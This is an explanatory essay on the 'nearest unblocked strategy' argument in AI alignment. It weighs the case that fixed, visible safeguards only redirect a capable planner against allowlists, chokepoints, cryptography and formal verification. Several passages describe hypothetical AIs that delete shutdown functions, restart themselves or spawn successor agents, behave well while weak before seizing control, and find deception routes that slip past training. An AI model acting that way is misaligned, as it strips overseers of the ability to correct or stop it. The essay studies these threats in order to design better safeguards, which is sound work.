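# Nearest unblocked strategy and the case against fixed, visible safeguards

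## What the argument says and where it came from

The nearest unblocked strategy is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers forbid an AI one harmful plan, and the AI switches to a similar plan that the ban does not cover. The usual example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which finds that heroin would do this. When its programmers forbid it to administer heroin, it turns to cocaine, which has much the same effect. Some writers conclude from cases like this that any fixed safeguard a dangerous AI can study beforehand only changes how the AI does its damage.

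### The happiness example

The example comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the mid-2010s for Arbital, a website meant to explain difficult subjects. The article's version runs for many more rounds. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Then the programmers give it more computing power, and it becomes able to conceive of plans involving heroin. They catch the plan in time and take 100 points off the score of any event in which the AI administers heroin. After penalising cocaine, they work through the official schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI starts planning research into a new drug that isn't on it. They penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. It plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising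 campaign so that people take heroin of their own accord. The programmers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. All seems well until the AI, by now so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, finds the option of altering human brains so that they flood themselves with their own opiates.

Each ban in the story makes the AI give up the plan it describes, but the AI can then switch to a similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. In symbols, the AI starts with a scoring rule U₁ and finds the plan X₁ that scores highest under it. The programmers dislike X₁, so they add a penalty P₁, which is negative for the plans it covers and zero for all others. The new rule is U₂ = U₁ + P₁. For a while the best plan under U₂ looks acceptable. Then the AI's options grow, and the best plan becomes X₂, which resembles X₁ but differs just enough that P₁ doesn't cover it. Suppose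 heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and telling jokes 10. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to −10 but leaves cocaine at 88, still 78 points ahead of the jokes the programmers wanted.

An AI can behave this way without ill will. An earlier version of the article, kept in LessWrong's revision history as "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", says explicitly that the AI has no hidden preference for what is forbidden. The AI looks for high scores rather than for similar plans as such, but a plan that resembles a high-scoring plan tends to score well for the same reasons. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong reasons the same way in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, where a cleaning robot forbidden to break white vases breaks a blue one.

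### Planners, patches and rich domains

A *planner*, or optimizer, is a system that searches over possible plans and picks the one that scores best by its own criterion. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop a class of harmful plans, such as a term in an AI's objective, a lock, a wall or a law. A *patch* is a safeguard that someone adds after observing or foreseeing a particular bad behaviour. *Redirection* is a planner's switch to another plan, target or time after a safeguard blocks its first choice. Criminologists, who study redirection in burglars, call it displacement.

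The programmers in the story were writing a *blocklist*, which permits everything except what it names. They could instead have written an *allowlist*, which permits only what it names. An allowlist of organising files, telling jokes and carrying rubbish would have ruled out cocaine even if nobody had thought of it, but it would also have ruled out every useful task that nobody thought to include. Yudkowsky still prefers allowlists. He wants AIs to work within conservatively drawn categories of plan that people have actively approved, rather than in the space of all conceivable plans minus a set of banned ones.

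Blocklists work in some settings. If a rule in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) forbids a player the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none serves the same purpose. That check is impossible in a *rich domain*, a setting with too many possible plans for anyone to list all those that would serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the word "poisonous". People can express the concept in one word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary, and a list of known poisons marks only a small part of it.

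Yudkowsky's more general term for such difficulties is "patch-resistant", which Arbital's *Patch resistance* applies to problems where most simple solutions will fail and recreate the difficulty somewhere else. This usually happens because what the designers want is too complicated for any short description, as with happiness, or because the unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal, so the AI has reason to return to it in any way still available. The standard example is avoiding shutdown, since an AI that has been switched off can't achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

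A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. Yudkowsky draws a parallel with attempts to make early AI programs reason about a burglar alarm. An alarm suggests a burglar and an earthquake sets off alarms, but an alarm together with an earthquake does not suggest a burglar. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic had to keep adding rules for special cases, until Bayesian networks made those rules unnecessary by representing causes and probabilities directly. Whether a problem counts as patch-resistant also depends on what people know at the time. According to the revision history of the LessWrong entry, someone may call the nearest unblocked strategy patch-resistant and still believe that a goal system covering everything people value would remove most of the problem, provided they add that nobody yet knows how to build one.

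### Eurisko and the naval war game

The happiness story is invented, but Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University, is an early real case. Its task was to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on futuristic warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could check every legal design. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet, and most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko simulated thousands of battles between its own designs. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons, and it won easily. Lenat described the episode in the second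 and third parts of his series "The Nature of Heuristics", both published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983.

Part of its strength came from gaps in the rules. Each fleet had to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the fighting, in ships serving as fuel tenders. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, the second paper of the series, recounts how one of Eurisko's rules of thumb led to the idea of using warships as the tenders. When a ship in the front line was damaged, a fresh one from the rear took its place. The rules explicitly allowed this exchange, but players had used it only in desperation, at the end of a near-stalemate. The tournament directors responded by slowing the exchange from 1982 onwards. According to Lenat, their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Exploiting one of the new loopholes involved having a damaged ship fire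 on itself and sink, so that it would not slow down the rest of the fleet.

*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) records the organisers' side, in a draft of fifteen numbered changes for the new season. Several of them answer tactics of the kind Eurisko had used. One gives every ship at least a small chance of being hit, and another abolishes repairs during play. Other changes show that human players also looked for loopholes. Many had tried to get round a limit on pilots by using robots, and the draft proposed making the existing rule against robots more specific. Another new rule allowed a raiding ship between two enemy ships to be fired on only by those two. Before the rule came into force, a reviewer pointed out in a note on the draft that a player might use it to hide a huge battlecraft between two small fighters.

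Eurisko won again in 1982, with a fleet that complicates the word "nearest". Lenat's *EURISKO*, the third paper, describes the new fleet as mostly very fast ships with no armour, close to the opposite of the previous year's. The program carried over general advice it had worked out in the first season, such as a preference for designs that are nearly but not quite extreme. That advice also saved time. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes Lenat as saying that the final rules came out only a week or so before the second tournament, and that Eurisko would have needed longer than a week in its first year. The organisers eventually stopped it by telling Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he stayed away.

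It is unclear how much of this the program did. Lenat went through its results every morning, threw out rules he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion, thinks it likely that Lenat won the tournament and used Eurisko as a tool for calculations too tedious to do by hand. This doubt matters more for judging what Eurisko could do alone than for the nearest unblocked strategy, because a man and a program searching the rules together are still a planner, and that planner still found a new fleet when the rules changed.

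### Fixed and visible

Tournament rules are both *fixed* and *visible*, two properties that are easy to confuse. They are fixed because, once play begins, they do not change in response to what a player does. They are visible because a player can read them, or work them out, before acting. A safeguard can have either property alone. An alarm wire buried under a lawn and never moved is fixed, but a burglar cannot see it. A goalkeeper is visible to the striker, but moves when the striker does. A garden wall is both fixed and visible, and so is a published law while it remains in force.

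### From objectives to defences

Yudkowsky's article is about what designers write into an AI's objective, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to that focus in the comments. He agreed with the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build an AI to maximise something and then rule out the bad results with ad hoc penalties, "because that looks totally doomed". He expected sensible designers to avoid explicit goals of that kind altogether. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's alternatives would probably turn out to maximise something too, once someone spelled out how they worked.

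The objection is weaker when the safeguard is outside the AI, because then nobody needs to have written a list of penalties. Yudkowsky's main example of patch resistance is partly of this kind. Programmers give an AI a shutdown function. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function, because it will achieve more if it keeps running. The programmers penalise the deletion, so the AI arranges to restart after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a second agent to carry on its work while it is off. The patches are still terms in an objective, but they protect a control that people hold over the machine. Yudkowsky's general conclusion also refers to a course of action blocked by "a specific obstacle", which could mean a locked door as well as a penalty.

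The reasoning carries over up to a point. A penalty makes a plan worth less to the planner, and a lock makes the plan less likely to succeed. Either way, that plan drops in the ranking, the others stay where they were, and the search returns the best of what is left. But a lock also gives the AI a reason to remove it, which a penalty counted in the AI's own score does not, so breaking the lock becomes another possible plan.

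People who apply the argument to defences usually imagine an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improvement makes the next one quicker, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Within weeks or days, the AI is far more capable than the people in charge of it. Its goal is not quite the one they intended, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the AI off and it controls more money, machines and energy. It therefore behaves well while it is weak, and moves to seize control when it expects to succeed.

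In that scenario the defenders have no time to invent new defences once the attempt begins, so they must rely on those they prepared, such as power grids and laboratories hardened against intrusion, plans for cutting off data centres or running hospitals without computers, and laws about what an AI may own or operate. These defences are largely fixed, because events move faster than people can revise them. They are also largely visible, because officials publish laws, engineers publish standards, and a fallback plan that thousands of people must follow is hard to keep secret. The AI can read all of it and choose a plan that none of it covers. Tournament directors can rewrite the rules for next year, but a society that has lost control to an AI may not get another chance to revise its defences.

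Much then depends on how good the next plan is. Lenat had to redesign his entry when the tournament rules changed, but he still won. A player barred from the centre square in noughts and crosses has no substitute for it. An AI that finds the power grid hardened may have another plan that works as well, no other plan, or one that is slower, more likely to fail or easier to notice. How often each case would arise in the real world is an open question.

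## The case that a fixed, visible safeguard only redirects the planner

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think that an AI much more capable than people would nearly always find another plan that works. They have given their reasons over about ten years, in Arbital's articles, in Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), in several essays by Soares, and in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), whose title they mean literally. That same month, MIRI (2025) argued on its blog that even a single AI project, under tight international controls and with all others banned, would most likely end in everyone's death. Most of these works are about an AI's aims, and only some are about the defences around it, so a reader has to assemble the case against fixed, visible safeguards from several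 of them.

### When the problem arises

At the end of his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered to add a note on the conditions that produce the problem. Arbital's article lists three of these conditions.

For a safeguard to redirect an AI, the AI has to choose plans by their consequences, or at least by a search that may find another plan meeting the same criterion when one is blocked. A music box doesn't meet this condition, since it just skips the note when a pin is missing. Soares expects dangerous AIs to meet it because of what people want them for. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he writes that developers are trying to build AIs that can bring about narrow results over long periods, such as a cure for cancer printed on a sheet of paper. An AI that can do this will behave as if it cares about outcomes, whatever is going on inside it.

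The domain also has to be rich, and Yudkowsky holds that almost all real-world domains are.

Finally, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess shows why this is a separate condition. The game is too complicated for people to say which moves are good, yet nobody has to keep patching a chess program's criterion for good play, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as a win. More search only makes the program better at what its designers wanted. No such definition exists for a good human life. If an AI's concept of "bad" matched people's in every respect, the programmers in the happiness story could have told it to make people happy but not in any bad way, and that instruction would have been enough. Yudkowsky doubts that programmers could convey the concept through examples labelled "not this", since the examples would leave too many of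 its dimensions unspecified.

Readers have disputed the condition about consequences more than the other two. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reprints three parts of the book's online supplements, and several commenters objected that the reasoning treats an AI as a perfect maximiser of some score. They pointed out that humans, animals and language models routinely depart from that ideal, and that rules or habits triggered by the situation often explain behaviour better. This is a good reason not to treat the happiness story as a forecast. But Arbital's condition requires much less than perfect maximising. A program that tries a second method when the first fails already meets it, at least for that task. The objection leaves open whether an AI would treat a prohibition as one more failed attempt or as a reason to stop.

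### The advantage stays where it was

Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) explains why a planner might keep coming back to a forbidden aim. Suppose developers train an AI never to deceive them, but deceiving them would still get it more of what it is after. The training has taught the AI to avoid certain recognisable thoughts, but it hasn't changed the fact that deception is useful. The developers have also taught the AI general methods, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle, and rewarded it for combining these in new ways to exploit whatever facts are useful. Sooner or later, some combination may exploit the fact that deception is useful without passing through any thought that looks deceptive. Developers can train away open deception without making the AI much less useful, but training away its ability to combine methods would ruin it for difficult work.

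Soares illustrates this with an invented story that he himself describes as implausibly detailed. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and asked why the AI in it uses such an elaborate workaround when the nearest unblocked strategy should be far more mundane. Soares called this a fair question but did not answer it. The answer matters for safety because, if mundane workarounds usually come first, developers will have a chance to see several before an elaborate one appears.

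Soares sees two solutions. Developers could understand the AI's thinking well enough to ensure it never works out that it should deceive its operators, which he considers much harder than people assume. Or they could make that conclusion false, so that the AI could think about the question as hard as it liked and correctly decide against deception. A good lock works in this second way. A thief can still think about opening the safe, but he would be wrong to conclude that he could. The lock's weakness is that it changes the facts only about the plans it covers.

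*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, one of MIRI's supplements to the book, observes that solving hard problems largely consists of getting round obstacles. A guardrail that makes a goal harder to reach is one more obstacle, and the same kind of thinking can be used to get round it. The supplement adds that safeguards matter most when an AI's aims are wrong, which is also when the AI has a reason to look for loopholes in the safeguards.

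That incentive would disappear if designers could build an AI that accepts correction, a property MIRI calls *corrigibility*. Arbital's article concedes that the happiness story might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing from them and let them edit its goals. MIRI's researchers spent years on a small mathematical version of the problem, and their attempts show how a patch can fail even in a simple model. An AI starts with a scoring rule U₁, "follow the user's instructions", and pressing a button is supposed to switch it to U₂, "shut down with as few side effects as possible". While the AI runs on U₁, it has the usual reason to avoid shutdown, so it tries to keep people away from the button.

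A natural repair is to give the AI a single rule, V, that equals U₁ if nobody has pressed the button and U₂ if somebody has. The AI then prefers whichever outcome it expects to score higher. If it expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it will still try to stop people from pressing the button. If those values are reversed, it gains by frightening its users into pressing it. If the programmers rescale the two rules so that both outcomes score 10, the AI becomes indifferent, but only until one of those values changes. A setback that lowers the value of working to 7 gives it a reason to have the button pressed.

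Workshops with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, produced no good solution, although MIRI admits that the problem has had far less attention than string theory. The institute takes the difficulty as a sign that correction conflicts with planning itself. The commenters who distrust the perfect maximiser think the difficulty may come from building one into the toy model. The failure to find a solution is consistent with both explanations.

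### Two more premises

Another Arbital article, *AI safety mindset*, likens work on AI safety to computer security, in which defenders face intelligent opponents who search creatively for any flaw. The comparison applies to a locked server room as much as to an objective. But the argument extends to every kind of safeguard only if we also assume that the safeguard stays fixed while it matters and that the planner can see it.

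Yudkowsky expects the safeguard to be fixed because he thinks people will get only one attempt, which "AGI Ruin" calls the "first critical try". People can experiment on weak AIs because they survive the failures. Once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky writes that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

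Defenders can revise their safeguards as often as they like beforehand, but one of the supplements reprinted on LessWrong explains why that may not help enough. Someone who is thinking of making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. In the town, however, the residents can still beat Bob up and take the job away, and he never has the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory has no real prospect of taking over, so its good behaviour there tells people little about what it would do if it had one. The example is a better warning about testing an AI's behaviour than about testing safeguards, since engineers can attack a safeguard themselves without waiting for the AI to do it.

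As for visibility, MIRI's example of the button assumes that the AI might find the button described in its own documentation or source code. "AGI Ruin" says that developers train AIs on terabytes of text from the internet and make no effort to keep them from learning how people build and train them. An AI needs to know which of its plans a safeguard would block, but it doesn't need the safeguard's full blueprint. If it is wrong about which plans would fail, it may choose a blocked one and get caught.

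### The argument in symbols

Let X be the set of plans available to the planner, and let U(x) be the value of plan x by the planner's own criterion. With no safeguard in place, the planner picks x*, the plan in X with the highest U. A safeguard now blocks a set of plans B. The planner picks x′, the best plan in X that lies outside B. The safeguard has cost it

c(B) = U(x*) − U(x′).

With heroin at 90 and cocaine at 88, as before, a ban on heroin lowers the AI's score by 2 points. The programmers set the penalty at 100, but the AI avoids it by switching to cocaine, so a penalty of a million would also lower its score by 2 points. In general, however severely a safeguard penalizes the plans it covers, the planner never loses more than c(B), which depends on the best plan the safeguard doesn't cover.

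A safeguard barely lowers the planner's score if it misses even one good plan. Suppose a thousand plans score within 1 point of the best. A safeguard that blocks 999 of them lowers the planner's score by at most 1 point, since the planner can still use the remaining one. The richness of the domain matters because defenders have to find every plan near the top to prevent this. Armstrong adds, in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, that the behaviour people ban was probably a high-scoring one, since the AI was already attempting it. People therefore tend to ban plans at the top of the ranking, which they have seen the AI attempt, and know much less about the plans just below.

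A safeguard can still be useful when it barely hinders the planner. A delivery robot forbidden to cross a flower bed goes round it, which takes ten seconds longer and saves every flower. A safeguard fails only if the next plan is nearly as harmful to people as well as nearly as good for the planner. That is likely when the harm and the value come from the same thing. An AI that takes over power stations for their electricity will do similar damage by taking over different ones. When the harm is only a side effect, as with the flowers, the planner may well have a harmless plan that is just as good for it.

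The formula also shows why the problem comes back. If the set of plans grows, because the AI has become more capable or because the world contains new machines for it to use, while B stays the same, every plan that was open before is still open. The value of the best open plan can therefore rise or stay level but can't fall. Any test the defenders ran covered only the old plans. "AGI Ruin" warns that a problem may recur after a first patch has suppressed it, and that a sharp gain in capability may bring back several problems at about the same time. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behaviour fitted that purpose well enough. Then a burst of new technology, including contraception, broke many of the old assumptions at once. This is a single case, and natural selection can't look ahead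 as engineers can, but it shows that a long record of good behaviour can depend on certain options not yet being available.

### How small is small?

Everything so far depends on how quickly value declines from the best plan to the next-best ones. The following illustration is not Yudkowsky's or Soares's. Suppose a planner has a million plans, and the value of each is an independent random draw from the same distribution. A safeguard blocks exactly the best 1,000, so the planner has to use the 1,001st.

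If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best plans all have values just below 1, and the average gap between neighbouring plans is about a millionth. A planner that drops 1,000 places therefore loses about 1,000 times that, or 0.1 per cent.

An exponential distribution has no ceiling, but high values become rarer at a steady rate. With an average value of 1, the expected value of the best plan is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, which is about 14.4. Blocking the top 1,000 plans removes the first 1,000 terms, which add up to about 7.5, so the planner loses roughly half of the expected value.

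In a Pareto distribution, a few values are far larger than the rest, as with personal incomes. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum value of 1, the chance that a plan is worth more than v is 1/v². The best of a million plans then has an expected value of about 1,772, and the 1,001st about 32. A safeguard that blocks the best 1,000 plans therefore reduces the expected value of the best available plan by 98 per cent. Blocking only the single best plan would cut it in half.

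| How plan values are spread | Best of a million plans | Best plan outside the ban | Fall | Best open plan after 100,000 new ones appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 52% | 12.1 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 1,772 | 32 | 98% | 560 |

So the same ban on the same number of plans may cause the planner a small loss or a near-total one. Arbital's three conditions don't determine which. A rich domain guarantees many plans, but the Pareto planner has a million and still loses nearly everything.

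The last column of the table is more favourable to Yudkowsky. It covers the case where the planner gains 100,000 new plans, a tenth of its original stock, drawn from the same distribution and all outside the old ban. The exponential planner then recovers to 84 per cent of its original best value and the Pareto planner to 32 per cent. If the planner gains a million new plans, its expected best value returns at least to its original level under any distribution, because the planner in effect draws the whole set again. A safeguard that greatly reduces the planner's best value today may therefore reduce it very little once its options have doubled, unless somebody extends the ban.

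There is some reason to expect plans' values to bunch near the top. If the planner wants one thing, such as lasting control, and its plans differ only in how likely they are to achieve it, then U(x) is a probability and can't exceed 1. When many plans already succeed nine times in ten, the best can't be far ahead of them, as it can be under a Pareto distribution. A safeguard that leaves even one of those plans open lowers the planner's chance of success by at most ten percentage points. But the limit of 1 doesn't guarantee that any plans come close to it. A weaker planner might have one plan with a 60 per cent chance of success and a million with less than 1 per cent, and would lose nearly all its chance of success if defenders blocked the best one. Whether the loss is small thus depends partly on how capable the planner is. Plans may also differ in speed, expense and the size of the prize,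 none of which has to stop at 1.

The assumption of independence is less realistic. It overstates the defenders' ability by letting them pick out exactly the 1,000 best plans. If they blocked 1,000 at random, the best plan would remain open 999 times in 1,000. But it also omits an advantage defenders have, because real safeguards block related plans together. A locked door stops every plan that depends on entering through it, including those the locksmith never thought of.

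Suppose the million plans fall into 1,000 families of 1,000, and all the plans in a family have the same value because they rely on the same step. If a safeguard misses even one plan in the best family, the planner loses nothing, as in the heroin and cocaine case. If the safeguard blocks the shared step, the planner has to move to the second-best family. Its expected loss is then 0.1 per cent if the families' values are uniform, 13 per cent if they are exponential and 50 per cent if they are Pareto. If the ten best families all rely on one step, blocking it raises the expected loss to 1, 39 or 82 per cent respectively. The defenders can do this without listing all 10,000 plans, but they have to know about the shared step.

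### What would have to hold of walls and laws

One of Arbital's conditions, the difficulty of specifying everything people value, applies fully only to AI objectives. It explains how an AI might come to have harmful aims, whereas a thief's aims need no explanation. The builder of a bank vault needs only a way to keep thieves from the money, not a complete specification of value. Laws fall in between. A law against entering a building needs no theory of value, but a law against causing harm has to define harm, which raises the same difficulty.

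The other conditions must also hold for walls and laws. When a plan is blocked, the person or machine must look for another way to reach the same goal, which a burglar acting on impulse may not do. There must also be more ways to reach that goal than the defenders can list, which is plausible for a city but less so for a vault with one door. An allowlist is meant to avoid this second condition by permitting only the actions on the list.

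The premises that a safeguard is fixed and visible are easier to satisfy inside an AI than outside it. An AI that ranks plans by a score that includes a penalty automatically takes the penalty into account, even if it could not describe it. Programmers can no longer revise the penalty once the AI can resist being edited. Outside the AI, whether a safeguard is fixed or visible varies from case to case. A guard can change a patrol's route during a break-in, while a parliament may need a year to amend a statute. A burglar can read the statute but may know nothing about the patrol.

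Last, the planner's next plan must be nearly as good for the planner and nearly as bad for everyone else. If a thief finds a bank's vault locked and steals a bicycle outside instead, the lock has redirected him, but it has also protected the bank's money.

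## The case that some fixed safeguards leave no route open

The loss c(B) is small only if a good plan remains outside the blocked set B. If B contains every harmful plan, the best remaining plan is harmless no matter how long the planner searches or how well it knows the safeguard, and nobody has to revise the safeguard. On this view, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares applies only to incomplete safeguards. Most fixed safeguards are incomplete, but some may block every harmful plan.

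Nobody can list every harmful plan in a rich domain, but defenders can sometimes block a whole set of plans without listing them, as a locked door blocks every plan that depends on walking through it.

### Approving plans instead of banning them

The allowlist, which Yudkowsky recommends, works this way. It can be fixed and visible, because an AI that reads a list of three permitted tasks learns nothing about how to carry out a fourth. It also forbids new inventions until somebody approves them.

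How much is lost depends on how narrowly people draw the permitted categories. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the choice with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several categories fit these answers. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, "all odd numbers" permits 50, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" permits 9, "prime numbers from 3 to 19" permits 7, and the narrowest category, which contains only the four approved numbers, permits 4. The article calls for a category that is simple but permits as few cases as possible.

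If the person meant all odd numbers, an AI that learns the prime category will refuse 43 of the 50 acceptable numbers. If the person meant the primes and the AI learns "all odd numbers", it will accept 43 numbers that it should have refused. The second mistake is worse than the count suggests, because a planner doesn't choose at random among its permitted options. If larger numbers score higher by its criterion, it will choose 99, the permitted number least like the examples. A permitted category can therefore fail even if it is wrong only in remote cases, and the nearest unblocked strategy is then on the allowlist itself.

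A commenter on Arbital describes two ways to define a burrito for an AI that may make only burritos. Designers could hope that the AI extends the concept to new cases as people intend, which the commenter considers hopeless. Or they could define a burrito as anything that a particular checking process would accept, given enough time. The AI then only has to predict what the checker would accept, and if it can learn which things are definitely burritos, it can earn its reward by making only those. This task is more manageable, but the definition permits a poisoned burrito if the checker would accept one.

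Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful plan. With 20 permitted steps, an AI can form 20¹⁰ different ten-step plans, or about ten trillion, so the domain is rich again. This hardly matters for a lift, which can do very little whatever the order of its steps, but it matters a great deal for the AIs that Soares expects people to want, such as one that finds a cure for cancer, where nobody can approve the steps before the discovery has been made.

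### Steps that every route shares

A *chokepoint* is a step that every workable plan must include, so defenders who block it stop all those plans. If no single step is common to every plan, blocking a few steps together may still stop them all, and a theorem that the mathematician Karl Menger proved in 1927 gives the number required. In a network where each link is a step and each route from start to goal is a plan, the minimum number of links that defenders must cut to block every route equals the maximum number of routes that share no links with one another.

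If five routes share no link, each cut stops at most one of them, so defenders need at least five cuts. More surprisingly, if five is the largest number of routes that share no link, five well-chosen cuts are always enough, even if the network contains thousands of overlapping routes.

Suppose a planner needs a part that only three suppliers sell, and each supplier's part can go through any of four separate workshops that no other supplier uses. There are twelve routes, so defenders who close the workshops one at a time need twelve closures. But any four routes must include two that use the same supplier, so at most three routes can have no links in common, and by Menger's theorem three closures are enough. The defenders can close the planner's access to the three suppliers. If a fifth workshop opens for each supplier, the number of routes rises to fifteen, but the same three closures block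 the new routes too.

Defenders who can close only two routes face a different problem, which Eitan Israeli and Kevin Wood studied in "Shortest-Path Network Interdiction" (2002). In their model, a defender with a limited budget removes or lengthens some links, and an opponent who can see the result takes the shortest remaining route. If the routes take 10 days through the first supplier, 14 through the second and 30 through the third, the defender should close the first two, which delays the opponent by 20 days, whereas closing the second and third would cause no delay.

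One of their methods has a computer alternate between the two sides. It finds the best closures against the routes on its list, then finds the opponent's shortest route past those closures, adds that route to the list and repeats. The heroin and cocaine story follows the same pattern, but here the steps are calculated before anyone gets hurt. Unlike the programmers in that story, the computer eventually finishes, because its network has a finite number of routes and nobody adds more while it works.

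A real planner may have routes that are missing from the defenders' map. A complete cut divides the network into a start side and a goal side, and one unmapped link between them is enough to defeat it, though unmapped links within either side don't help the planner cross. If a fourth supplier, unknown to the defenders, offers a route that takes 16 days, closing the other three delays the planner by only six days.

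Defenders therefore need to be very sure that they have found every route. If there are 100 places where an unknown route might exist, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one exists is 63 per cent. Confidence is easiest to justify when physics forces every route through the same step. Every known type of nuclear weapon needs fissile material such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is why international inspectors concentrate on those materials. Confidence is harder to justify when the shared step is buying from one of three suppliers, because no law of physics prevents a fourth from going into business.

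### A public design and a secret key

Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed safeguards for an opponent who knows how they work. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but if it relies on a secret design, it has to replace all its equipment once the enemy learns that design.

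A common type of cryptographic key consists of 128 random binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The safeguard is fixed and its design is fully public, yet the only good plan it leaves open is to enter the right key.

According to the reasoning about c(B), a safeguard that leaves one good plan unblocked should barely hinder the planner. The cipher is an exception because the planner can't tell which plan is the good one. An opponent may know the rule that decides which keys fail and still have to guess which key works. Keeping one random choice secret is enough, as it can be for a guard who patrols at random times.

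All this assumes that nobody can do better than guessing. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s for one cipher, the one-time pad. Its key must be random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused, so the two parties have to exchange at least as much key as text. That is impractical for the internet, which relies on shorter keys and on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving such a problem, but they have no proof that the problem itself is hard. In general form, such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, a conjecture that is still open.

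### Machine-checked guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using proofs to secure far more than ciphers. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Chips would run only software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. Laboratory machines, drones and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks each action against fixed rules before allowing it.

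An AI could write these proofs even if nobody trusted it. Finding a proof may require searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking one is mechanical. One widely used system of formal mathematics has a checker of about 300 lines. So the defenders need a correct checker and a requirement that rules out what they fear, even if the planner is smarter than they are.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe how such checks might stop a terrorist group that uses AI to create and spread a virus. The design software, the data centre, the chip factory, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety. If every route had to pass all five checks, any one check without a gap would block them all. Even if each check had a 63 per cent chance of containing a gap, the chance that all five did would be only about one in ten, provided the gaps were independent. But many of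 the checks would depend on the same kinds of secure chip and cryptographic signatures, so a single flaw could create gaps in several at once.

They also argue that only a proof of safety is enough, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem says that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that fits those axioms. They infer that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a powerful AI may find. This follows only if the axioms describe the machine completely. If they leave something out, a property may lack a proof because it fails in some other machine that fits them, while the real machine is safe. The opposite case is more worrying for defenders, since a proof may be valid for the machine described when the real machine is different.

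Andrew Dickson's objection in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) centres on that second case. Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributed roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, which means that perfect software would have left about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

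Biology is harder still. A proof that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would need to cover what it does over years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with better science, a buyer who holds a valid proof about a DNA machine would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

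A commenter on Dickson's post calls the criticism unfair to a related proposal, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Their proposal has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the model. Their examples are narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating human bodies.

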